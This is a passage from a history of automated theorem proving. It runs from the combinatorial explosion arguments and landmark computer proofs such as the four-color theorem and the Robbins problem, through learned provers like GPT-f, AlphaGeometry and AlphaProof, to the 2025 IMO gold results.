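But the theorem does not rule out a machine that proves important theorems. As with resolution, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, though it may never stop if there is none. The theorem also concerns infinitely many statements at once, so it implies nothing about whether a machine can prove a particular one. Simon and Newell's prediction, made more than twenty years later, did not contradict Church and Turing.

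Michael Rabin moved the argument from what is possible in principle to what is possible in practice. His 1974 address "Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence" drew on his results with Michael Fischer about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A program can decide every statement in that theory, and Martin Davis's 1954 program used a known procedure for doing so. Fischer and Rabin proved that every such procedure is extremely slow on some statements. For any large enough n, at least one statement of length n takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, for example, some statement of 100 symbols could take more than 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308.

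Rabin suggested that the shortest proof of even a rather short sentence would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impractically long. This claim is much stronger than the theorem, which guarantees only that some such sentences exist.

Kurt Gödel had been more hopeful in March 1956, when he wrote to John von Neumann asking how long the best possible machine would take to find out whether a statement has a proof of length n. Trying every possible proof takes exponential time, but Gödel thought it possible that the time needed grows only in proportion to n or n². A machine could then completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. If the time grows in proportion to n², doubling the length of a proof from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the search time by 4, whereas in the b^d calculation it multiplies the time by 10^20.

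In the letter, Gödel anticipated the P versus NP problem, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, in which case Gödel's machine cannot exist. But Gödel asked about the hardest statements of each length, so even then a machine could be fast on the statements that mathematicians care about.

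### When every proof is too long

These results leave open whether a clever enough search could do well on a particular statement. In 1985 Armin Haken proved a limit that holds for every search strategy, because it applies to the proofs themselves. He used the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes, one to a hole. A resolution prover takes the problem as a list of clauses, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 1, or in hole 2, or …" and "pigeon 3 is not in hole 1, or pigeon 5 is not in hole 1". With ten holes, there are 561 clauses. Haken showed that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n, so for large n even a prover that never made a wrong step could not finish writing the proof.

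A person can prove the principle in a few lines. If no two pigeons shared a hole, we could remove the last pigeon and the last hole, moving any other pigeon in that hole to the removed pigeon's hole. This would leave one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, still with no sharing. Repeating the step would eventually leave two pigeons and one hole, still with no sharing, which is impossible.

Resolution cannot express this argument briefly because it has no way to define the new arrangement. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that if a resolution prover may introduce definitions, the length of the shortest proof grows only as a fixed power of n. Haken's theorem is therefore a limit on one way of writing proofs. Mathematicians introduce definitions all the time, and proof assistants such as Lean allow them. But a program that can introduce any definition has many more possible steps at each point, so good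 guidance becomes even more important.

### Dean and Naibo's argument

Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo, two philosophers who work on logic and computation, combined the older results into a single argument:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. The difficulty of deciding whether an arbitrary statement follows from the axioms is an accurate measure of how hard it is to find proofs.
2. For a wide range of axioms that mathematicians use, that decision problem has high computational complexity.
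3. If a problem has high computational complexity, it is inherently difficult to decide arbitrary cases of it with any computer that people can build and use.
4. Therefore AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions.

The second premise rests on theorems such as Church and Turing's. To defend the third, Dean and Naibo consider whether AI could escape the limits by doing many calculations in parallel. They answer that real chips have a fixed number of processors, which cannot keep up with problems of unlimited size. The arithmetic of b^d supports them, since a thousand processors can do at most the work of one that is a thousand times as fast.

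The first premise is the weak point because it measures the difficulty of the statements mathematicians work on by the difficulty of all statements. A special case can be much easier than the general problem. Dean and Naibo note that mathematicians have long had an easier primality test for numbers of the form 2^m − 1 than for numbers in general. They accept that the open questions people choose may be easier or harder than average, and call the issue "of considerable import". They know of no systematic attempt to settle it, although Rabin had already pointed out its significance.

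The chosen questions are probably easier, because mathematicians tend to pick conjectures that connect to existing theory and hope to find proofs a person can read. Fischer and Rabin, by contrast, constructed their hard statements by encoding very long computations in the language of addition. Practical experience with propositional logic also supports this. Every known method for deciding its statements takes exponential time in the worst case, yet in 2016 a program settled an open question by analyzing a formula with 3,745 variables. Checking every combination of true and false would have meant about 10^1127 cases, but the program needed a little over four years of processor time, spread across 800 cores.

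Human mathematicians are also a problem for the argument, because they have no general procedure for deciding statements either, yet Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Dean and Naibo would not deny this, because they claim that open questions are hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. Even if that is true, a computer could still be much better than any person at answering them.

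They later wrote a post for a mathematician's blog, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, and a logician made a similar objection in the comments. The logician wrote that people looking for an idea are also doing a kind of brute-force search, and that there is no particular reason why AI should not eventually match them. The logician worried that AI would make their own contributions pointless "maybe in 20 years", but not in the next few.

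### Brute force on simple statements

Dean and Naibo also cite as evidence three open questions that computers helped settle. A theorem prover solved a problem in algebra in 1996. The propositional program of 2016 solved a problem about coloring whole numbers. In work published in 2024, a language model helped find larger cap sets, collections of points with no three in a line. According to Dean and Naibo, the method in all three cases was brute force and the statement was logically simple.

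Brute force here means generating candidates and testing them, without using the mathematical content of the problem to decide what to try. A logically simple statement here is, roughly, one of the form "there is an n such that …", followed by a property that a computer can check. If such a statement is true, a program can prove it by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it succeeds. Most famous open questions about whole numbers instead begin with "for all n". Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking cases one by one could refute the conjecture by finding a counterexample, but could not prove it.

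The cap set result fits the brute-force description poorly. An exhaustive search for the largest cap set in eight dimensions would have to check more than 10^1975 sets. The system ran about 2.5 million rounds, in which the language model proposed short programs for building cap sets and the system kept the best ones. Dean and Naibo still call this brute force, since the model's training apparently had nothing to do with cap sets. But they acknowledge that something in the system cut the search enormously, and ask whether there is an explanation or whether the researchers simply had "good luck". By 2024 this was the most important question about the explosion argument, because a method that reliably cuts a search this much would greatly weaken the argument.

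They concluded that AI's influence on mathematics would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Machines might one day solve a high-profile problem, but they thought this "may still be a long way off".

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about two years later. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but Georg Kreisel showed in the 1950s that it is equivalent to a "for all n" statement. Jeffrey Lagarias published a particularly simple version in 2002. Write σ(n) for the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H(n) for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

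σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) × ln H(n)

For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so the inequality only just holds. A program could check numbers this way forever without proving the hypothesis.

The proof is therefore a clear exception to the pattern of logically simple statements. A defender could reply that "there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" has the simple form, and Dean and Naibo make this point about provability themselves. But "there is a proof of X" has that form for every theorem X, so logical simplicity in that sense does not distinguish easy problems from famous ones.

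Whether the proof was brute force depends on how broadly the term is used. A program could not have found it by trying every sequence of steps, because even two choices for each of its 17 million lines would give 2^17,000,000 possibilities, a number with more than five million digits. But Dean and Naibo's definition is broad enough to include a general-purpose language model, and Claude may have tried and discarded many ideas. They contrast brute force with reasoning by analogy, borrowing methods from distant fields, and developing new concepts, so a fair judgment depends on the ideas in the proof. If brute force does include whatever Claude did, calling a method brute force is no longer a reason to expect it to fail on important problems.

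Alpöge's guidance in the early stages does little to defend Dean and Naibo's conclusion, which was that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions, with or without human help. They had written in their blog post that mathematicians could take some comfort from the argument as long as no headline had announced an automated proof of a significant open question.

### What remains true

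The theorems behind the combinatorial explosion argument still hold. No program can decide every mathematical statement, and some short theorems have no proof short enough to write down. Faster computers alone still add only a few steps to an unguided search, and a failed search is still poor evidence that a statement is false, because the program may have stopped too early.

Guidance does not eliminate exponential growth either. Suppose a guide leaves an average of only 1.1 steps worth trying at each point. A proof of 20 steps then takes about 7 attempts, but a proof of 1,000 steps takes about 10^41. If the long proof can be divided into 50 lemmas of 20 steps each, the total falls to fewer than 350. To find long proofs, a system therefore has to find good intermediate statements as well as good next steps, and no theorem guarantees that it will find them for any particular problem.

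The critics were right about uniform search, but their argument included no estimate of how good search guidance could become or how fast it would improve. McCarthy expected progress on guidance, Lighthill thought people would have to supply it, and neither had a way to measure it. The combinatorial explosion argument was much better than the scoffing of the 1950s, but it was no more useful for predicting dates.

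## Landmark machine proofs without learning, 1976 to 2016

Despite the combinatorial explosion, computers played a large part in four well-known proofs between 1976 and 2016, using only rules that people had written. Their role was different each time, ranging from checking cases in a person's argument to finding the proof. Only finding the proof matches what Simon and Newell had predicted.

### The four-color theorem

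The four color theorem is that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976.

If some maps needed a fifth color, one of them would be the smallest. It could not contain a country with only three neighbors, because we could merge that country into one of its neighbors, color the smaller map with four colors, then separate the country again and give it the color that none of its neighbors has. Appel and Haken listed about 1,500 more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that none of the arrangements can occur in such a map, so no map needs a fifth color.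 The checking took around 1,200 hours of computing time, according to Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*.

Nobody could repeat the computer's part of the work by hand, and mathematicians argued about whether the whole argument counted as a proof. Beeson recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the journal's editors wanted a second, independently written program to confirm the result. Appel and Haken had worked out the whole strategy themselves, and the program carried out one very long step of it rather than searching for a proof.

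### The Robbins problem

A program did find the proof that solved the Robbins problem, which concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three equations. Two of them are familiar from ordinary addition: the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, and neither does the way they are grouped. The third is

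n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If + means "or" and n means "not", this equation is easy to confirm. "Neither x nor y" or "y but not x" amounts to "not x", and negating that gives x. It is much harder to tell whether the three equations are enough to derive every other law, such as n(n(x)) = x. Robbins could not prove that they are, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem without settling it.

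*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how the problem was solved at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. From 1979, Steven Winker looked for extra conditions under which the three equations would imply all the laws of Boolean algebra. Using ideas from the output of theorem provers, he proved by hand that it would be enough to show that some C and D satisfy n(C + D) = n(C).

McCune gave that search to EQP, his prover for problems that consist entirely of equations. EQP assumed the opposite, that n(x + y) never equals n(x), and looked for a contradiction by substituting equations into one another. McCune could limit the length of the equations it kept and change how it chose the next one to use. Finding a proof took fourteen searches with different settings, each lasting several days, and about five weeks of processor time in total, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics'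 *Robbins equation*.

The successful search ran for eight days and used 30 megabytes of memory. Dean and Naibo report that EQP generated 49,548 equations and reached a proof about fifteen lines long on October 10, 1996. The program had been running in the background, and nobody noticed the proof until the next day. A person can check a proof of that length, but McCune also had another prover, Otter, rebuild it in enough detail for a very simple program to check.

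### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved this in 1998, but their proof did not appear in full until 2006. It consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code, which made it very hard to check.

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) called it the most complex formal proof anyone had undertaken. The team was then using three proof assistants: HOL Light for the geometry and the main text, Coq for inequalities, and Isabelle for listing possible arrangements and solving optimization problems.

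The team formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture finished in 2014, using HOL Light and Isabelle. An ordinary processor can check the main formal statement in about five hours, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015). That statement only reduces the conjecture to three other claims, which take far more computing to verify. The project removed the doubt about a proof that people had already found. It also showed how much work formal proof required, since a team took eleven years to formalize one theorem.

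### The Pythagorean triples problem

The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same color. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that no such coloring exists. The numbers can be colored this way up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825.

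They turned the question into a formula with one variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are "3 is red, or 4 is red, or 5 is red" and "3 is blue, or 4 is blue, or 5 is blue". If a triple contains a number that belongs to no other triple, that number can take whichever color keeps the triple from being all one color, so they could ignore the triple. Repeating this step removed more than 40% of the variables.

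They then used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy every clause. It prunes its search by trying a value for one variable and filling in every other value that its choices so far force. For example, if 5 and 12 are both blue, then 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². If the forced values contradict each other, the solver adds a clause that forbids the combination of choices responsible, so it never explores that combination again.

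The program split the problem into a million parts, and each part into thousands more, by fixing the colors of numbers that were likely to force the colors of many others. Heule and colleagues estimated that the computation would take 300,000 processor hours with the standard heuristic for choosing those numbers. Heule adjusted the heuristic by hand for this problem and cut the total to about 35,000 hours, or two days on a cluster of computers.

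The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. A person can follow its last step. Every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one color and 625 and 7,800 the other. But 7,825 forms a triple with each of these pairs, so it cannot be either color. The program established the facts about the two pairs by working through an enormous number of cases, and Heule and colleagues do not know whether a human-readable proof exists.

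### When did the ten-year prediction come true?

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" by November 1967. Depending on how one interprets the quoted words, a computer first did so in 1996 or 2026, or has yet to do so.

One candidate predates the deadline. In 1966 someone using an interactive prover called SAM to prove a known theorem noticed that one of the program's equations answered a related open question. But a person spotted the result, and Beeson mentions it only in a footnote. He writes that the prediction came true on December 10, 1996, when *The New York Times* reported the Robbins proof on its front page, but his version of the prediction required only that the theorems be new.

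Colton came to the opposite conclusion in his survey, which he drafted in about 2002 and published in 2007. He could find no theorem that mathematicians considered important and that a computer had both discovered and proved. He accepted that the Robbins theorem was important, but Robbins had conjectured it. Other programs had produced conjectures without proving them. One of these programs, Graffiti, made conjectures about networks by testing formulas on a database of examples, and mathematicians wrote more than 60 papers about them. The theorems that computers had both discovered and proved were less important. At Argonne, for instance, a program generated formulas exhaustively, and Otter proved that some of them could each replace all the usual axioms of group theory, a branch of algebra.

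| Result | Who thought of the statement? | Who found the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-color theorem | People | People, with a computer checking cases |
| Graffiti's conjectures | Computer | People, for those that were true and that they could prove |
| Single axioms for groups | Computer | Computer |
| Robbins problem | People | Computer, after Winker had simplified the problem |
| Kepler conjecture | People | People, with computers doing calculations |
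| Pythagorean triples | People asked the question, a computer found the number 7,825 | Computer |

Others doubted that the Robbins theorem was important. The forum post *breakthrough in AI*, from the day of the *Times* story, placed the problem on the fringe between mathematics and logic. McCune wrote in *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* that he knew of a few theoretical applications but no practical ones.

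Simon and Newell's ten-year prediction came true in October 1996, 29 years late, if "discover" means finding the proof and the Robbins theorem is important enough. If it isn't, the prediction came true with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which is important by any reasonable standard. Neither proof counts if the computer must also think of the theorem. This stricter reading, which is Colton's, has the advantage of giving "discover" a meaning beyond "prove". But mathematicians credit Andrew Wiles with Fermat's Last Theorem even though Fermat stated it, and it seems odd to hold a computer to a higher standard. Without that requirement, the prediction took 39 years to come true, or 69 if the theorem must be famous.

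### What people forecast in these decades

The Fredkin Foundation tried to define success in advance. *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* (Amarel, 1984) circulated the foundation's announcement of a prize for mathematical discovery by computer. The foundation had a similar prize for chess and had recently paid $5,000 to the creators of the first program to reach master level. The American Mathematical Society took over the mathematics awards, and its *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* gives the criteria. The top award, the Leibniz Prize, was for a "substantial" theorem in which a computer played a major role. The work had to be good enough to compete for the society's own research prizes or even a Fields Medal.

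Hao Wang, J. A. Robinson and Winker won lesser Fredkin prizes for their work on theorem proving. The society lists no winner of the Leibniz Prize, and the funding eventually ended. Chess programs, meanwhile, improved from master level to beating the world champion in 1997.

Several optimists gave no date. Paul Cohen, who had solved one of the most famous problems in set theory, was convinced in 1983 that the future of mathematics lay in AI, according to Math Scholar's *Computer theorem prover verifies sophisticated new result* (2021). A colleague remembered him saying that computers would one day replace mathematicians. Quaife wrote in 1992 that provers would eventually be able to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, based on "a steady increase in the intelligence of theorem proving software". He was right about the hypothesis, but the proof came 34 years later from a language model, a kind of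 program he could hardly have had in mind, rather than from steady improvement in the provers of 1992.

*The QED Manifesto* (1994) was more a plan than a forecast. It proposed a computer system that "effectively represents all important mathematical knowledge and techniques", with every proof formally checked. According to *The QED Workshop*, researchers met at Argonne that May to consider whether such a system was desirable and feasible. Nobody built it. Mathlib, Lean's library, which took shape more than twenty years later, now comes closest.

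The *Times* was more excited. It wrote that the Robbins proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it", and that the computer had gained a toehold in pure mathematics. It also described the conjectures that computers had proved before as easy, but McCune corrected this, saying that many of those proofs had been quite difficult. Readers could reasonably have expected more such breakthroughs to follow. A few years later, Beeson counted fewer than 100 theorems for which a computer had found the first proof. He judged that "a five hundred page proof that answers a famous open question" was not imminent, and he was right for more than twenty years.

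The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a more detailed forecast in his 2000 essay "Rough Structure and Classification". He imagined a conversation, a few decades ahead, in which a computer helps a mathematician by suggesting standard arguments and pointing out simple counterexamples. Further into the century, he thought, mathematicians might have little left to do except learn to use such machines well. In May 2026 Gowers gave some of his own research questions to OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Pro. Haggstrom, in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, judged the result very close to a passable doctoral dissertation. The assistant Gowers imagined had arrived roughly when he forecast, and the more capable machines had arrived much earlier than he forecast.

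### Why these successes did not spread

None of these projects produced a program that mathematicians could simply give their next problem. The four-color and Pythagorean triples problems suited a computer because they reduce to a large but finite number of cases, and the Robbins problem did because it needs only equations built from two operations. People had to find those reductions. *Politics of Representation*, a history of automation in American mathematics, makes the general point that people must reformulate a task before they can give it to a computer.

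For most famous problems, nobody knew a suitable reformulation. Checking cases could never prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example. One can give a prover the axioms and have it search for a proof, but the search is far too large for the kind of guidance EQP had.

Even when a problem suited the available programs, running them took an expert. Colton mentions Padmanabhan, one of the few pure mathematicians who regularly used Otter. Padmanabhan always sent his theorems to McCune, who adjusted the settings, ran the search and emailed back the proofs. Most other mathematicians felt they already had all the computer tools they wanted.

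The experts' adjustments did not transfer well between problems. Heule's heuristic had three constants, which worked best at 8, 550 and 25 for the Pythagorean triples but at 0.1, 25 and 3.3 for random formulas of a similar shape. Heule and colleagues hoped to develop heuristics that would work on such problems without this tuning.

Simon gave Colton another explanation, complaining that researchers had largely replaced heuristics with complete methods, which are guaranteed to find a proof eventually but run into the combinatorial explosion on hard theorems. Colton thought this a little unfair, because some provers did use heuristics. He also pointed out that provers had found more use in checking hardware and software, where a guarantee is essential.

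That work was a success in its own right. When Nguyễn (2025) asked Lean users in *ATP approaches before 2019-2020* why the older methods had failed, one disagreed, saying they were excellent at finding bugs and worked in mathematics whenever someone could express a problem in a form they supported. Another said the old provers had done far better than modern AI on a recent project about simple algebraic equations.

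In 2016 a forecaster had little reason to expect a computer to prove a famous theorem soon. Heule's computation used about 180 times as many processor hours as EQP's successful run, on much faster processors, and it too settled a question that experts had carefully prepared for it. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted more results in combinatorics and algebra, but no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a very long time. That forecast depended on people continuing to guide the programs by hand, as Winker, McCune and Heule had done.

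## Learned heuristics, 2016 to 2025

In 2016, researchers began to replace hand-written guidance with neural networks, programs whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers after each batch of examples to bring the output closer to the right answer. A network trained on existing proofs can estimate which step is likely to come next without a hand-written rule, so its guidance is called a learned heuristic. In 2016 such networks could pick out useful theorems for an older prover. By July 2025 they could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the top school mathematics contest.

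### How much a better guess is worth

The earlier estimate of 10^20 sequences for a 20-step proof treated ten options at each step as equally promising. Suppose instead that a model picks a correct step with probability p each time. It gets all 20 steps right with probability p^20, so a program that starts again after every failure needs 1/p^20 attempts on average.

| Chance of picking a right step | Average attempts for a 20-step proof | Length of proof that takes about 1,000 attempts |
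|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a random choice from ten) | 10^20 | 3 steps |
| 0.5 | About a million | 10 steps |
| 0.8 | About 87 | 31 steps |
| 0.9 | About 8 | 66 steps |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 adds seven steps to the length of proofs within reach (last column), while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 35. This matters for forecasting because a model that improves steadily can look almost useless for years and then quickly become able to find long proofs.

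A proof checker can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose p is 0.5 and someone has supplied the statement that the proof should reach after ten steps, halfway through. The program can search for the first half until the checker accepts it, which takes about 1,000 attempts, then keep it and search for the second half. The total is about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. Without a checker, the program could not identify a correct first half, so it would have to get both halves right in the same attempt.

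Real proofs are less uniform than this. Many contain one step that is much harder than the rest, and a model that never suggests that step will fail no matter how many attempts it makes. For example, the usual proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the number N! + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any number from 2 to N, so its prime factors are all larger than N. In the forum thread that Nguyễn started, one user thought that Sledgehammer, a tool that runs older provers from within the proof assistant Isabelle, could probably complete the proof if someone gave it the expression N! + 1. Without the hint, finding that expression by listing possibilities would take longer. Learned models helped most with suggesting expressions of this kind.

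### Learning from human proofs

Current models are far stronger than the systems from before 2025, but forecasters at the time had to rely on those systems' scores.

*DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) used neural networks for the modest task of choosing relevant theorems for a conventional prover, E. Provers quickly run into the combinatorial explosion if they have to consider every theorem in a large library. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained networks to estimate how likely a given theorem was to help prove a given conjecture, then passed the highest-ranked theorems to E. E proved 67.9% of about 2,700 test theorems this way, compared with 65.1% when the ranking used human-designed features. Older methods had already proved all these test theorems automatically, so the test was not especially hard.

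The improvement was small, but the networks had learned from the text of the statements what experts previously had to design by hand. The networks also succeeded on different theorems from the hand-designed ranking, and one network and that ranking together covered 74% of the test set. A forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have concluded that learning would be only a useful addition to existing provers.

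Four years later, OpenAI's GPT-f wrote the proof steps itself. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained this language model, a neural network that predicts text, on a library of about 38,000 theorems in the formal language Metamath. Given a goal, it wrote a step that might prove it. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the model could use the rule that A = C follows from A = B and B = C, but it then had to choose B from infinitely many possible expressions. A good choice is 4 + 1, the library's definition of 5, which Polu and Sutskever thought a mechanical procedure could hardly discover.

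GPT-f's search worked as follows:

1. Take the open goal that the model reached by the most probable steps.
2. Sample 32 possible next steps from the model.
3. Use a Metamath checker to discard any steps that break the rules.
4. Add the new goals that the remaining steps create to the list, and repeat.

GPT-f proved 56.2% of the test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. It also found 23 proofs shorter than those in the Metamath library, and the library's maintainers accepted them. Some of the improvement came from a much larger model and more computing power, but knowledge from text written for people evidently helped too. In a smaller search, a version trained on web pages, mathematics papers, computer code and answers to mathematical questions before it was trained on formal proofs proved 42.6% of the theorems, while a model of the same size without that earlier training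 proved 31.6%.

### Learning from the program's own attempts

*Consult the Scholar* (Averill, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a weakness of models trained only on human proofs. Once such a model takes a step that no person would have taken, it faces a goal unlike any in its training data. Its next choice is more likely to be wrong, and the errors compound, so p in the calculation above falls as the search goes on.

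Reinforcement learning addresses this by training the model on its own attempts and making the choices that led to success more likely. It needs a huge number of attempts and a way to tell which ones succeeded. A proof checker does this almost perfectly, with very little computation.

GPT-f learned partly from its own searches. Polu and Sutskever added the proofs it found to its training data and used goals from its searches to teach the model to estimate whether a goal was provable. Two rounds of this raised its score from 42.6% to 47.2%. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta took the idea further in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022). Their system kept training the model that guided the search while the search ran, so the model improved as it went.

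The program also had to handle steps that leave several goals, all of which it must prove. A proof by induction, for instance, leaves two. The program estimated the chance of proving each goal and multiplied the results. If one step leaves goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, so a step that leaves a single goal with a chance of 0.5 looks better. After each round of the search, the program updated these estimates and spent more effort on the promising branches.

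The clearest evidence that this worked came from 160 mathematical identities, such as sin(4x) = (4 sin x − 8 sin³x) cos x. Lample and colleagues trained a model on much simpler, randomly generated theorems and gave it no proofs of the identities. Without further training, it never solved more than 36% of them, however often it tried. When it could learn from its own successful searches, it solved 91.3%, including one with a proof of 117 steps. Both versions made a similar number of attempts, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the difference.

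The results were less impressive on harder material. The system proved 82.6% of one set of Metamath theorems, but it had already attempted those statements during training. It proved 72.4% of theorems it had not seen, up from 61.2% before it began learning from its own searches. On miniF2F, a set of contest and school problems, it solved 41% of the test problems in Lean, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f's successor.

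Other work had models supply the intermediate lemmas. *FIMO* (2023) describes a method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which turns an ordinary-language proof by a person or a language model into a formal outline. An automated prover then tries to fill the gaps. DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese system from 2025, combined two models in a similar way. A general reasoning model wrote the skeleton of a Lean proof with placeholders, and a smaller specialized model filled in each one, according to slides from Harvard CS 2824, a 2026 course. For a 1992 IMO problem, the finished proof was about 280 lines long. This is a practical example of the saving from checked lemmas, except that here a model also proposes the lemmas.

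### AlphaGeometry and hand-written rules

The best direct comparison of learned and hand-written heuristics comes from geometry. Many geometry proofs need a new point or line that the problem does not mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides. No program can try every possible point, because there are infinitely many.

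*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine uses fixed rules to derive everything it can from the diagram. If that does not prove the theorem, the language model suggests a new point and the engine tries again.

Very few human geometry proofs exist in formal language, so the team generated its own training data. It drew random diagrams, let the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof needed. Points that the proof needed but the fact did not mention became training examples of points a solver has to add. The process produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which needed an added point.

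Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from past IMOs:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's algebraic method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| Older deduction engine alone | 7 |
| Engine with new rules for algebra | 14 |
| Improved engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Improved engine, with people's rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The hand-written rules were instructions such as "if two equal segments meet at a right angle, extend one of them by its own length". The improved engine solved four more problems with these rules than it did alone, and 11 more with the learned model instead. The team gave both a similar amount of computing power, so the comparison was reasonably fair. But the improved engine was also hand-written, and its algebra rules had added seven problems. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than AlphaGeometry's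 model but was almost no help, so at that time training on the right kind of problem mattered more than general knowledge.

### AlphaProof's training loop

In July 2024, Google DeepMind combined the same ingredients in a system for problems outside geometry. AlphaProof joined a language model to the learning method of AlphaZero, a program that had become superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. The company outlined the training in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024):

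1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from English into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement.
3. Lean checked the results, and the model trained on the proofs that Lean accepted.
4. The improved model tried again and could now solve harder problems. This went on for weeks and covered millions of statements.
5. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variants of each problem and trained on its proofs of those until it could solve the original.

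The loop depends on having problems of varied difficulty. If the model has a 0.5 chance of getting each step right, it will prove a 10-step theorem about once in 1,000 attempts, but a 20-step theorem only about once in a million. If training on the short proofs raises that chance to 0.6, the 20-step theorem takes about 27,000 attempts, and its proof becomes new training material. A model that starts with only very hard problems never succeeds, so it has nothing to learn from.

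Working on variants of a hard problem helps AlphaProof solve it. According to Rute's (2024) summary of an interview with Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI for science, if a problem asked for a proof about all numbers, AlphaProof might first try to prove it for even numbers, for fractions, or for numbers below some limit.

Translating the problems was easier because AlphaProof needed only the statements in Lean, and its search supplied the proofs. A bad translation could still be useful, since the system could learn from disproving a false statement.

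At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. An improved version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. The systems did not work under contest conditions. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

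Timothy Gowers, who helped grade the solutions, wrote that one of the program's constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) quotes him as saying the program sometimes found the "magic key" to a problem. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, said such systems were not yet solving open research problems.

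### Reasoning in ordinary prose

A year later, language models reached gold without formal proofs. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train them to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In a training loop that resembles AlphaProof's, the model writes many solutions to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the reasoning behind the good ones more likely.

*AI in math and theoretical physics* (Douglas, 2025) lists three ways to grade a model's results: a computer can check them, people can judge them, or developers can train another model to imitate people's judgments. When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. A correct answer does not show that the reasoning was sound, so models that write proofs need a grader that checks the argument.

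In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model of this type had scored 35 points out of 42 at that year's IMO, the minimum for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limits.

Each solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, which again was in combinatorics. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover all but one square in every row and column of a 2,025 by 2,025 grid. Leaving the squares on a diagonal uncovered and filling each row with strips takes 4,048 tiles. The answer is 2,112, and showing this requires a much less obvious arrangement and a proof that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles.

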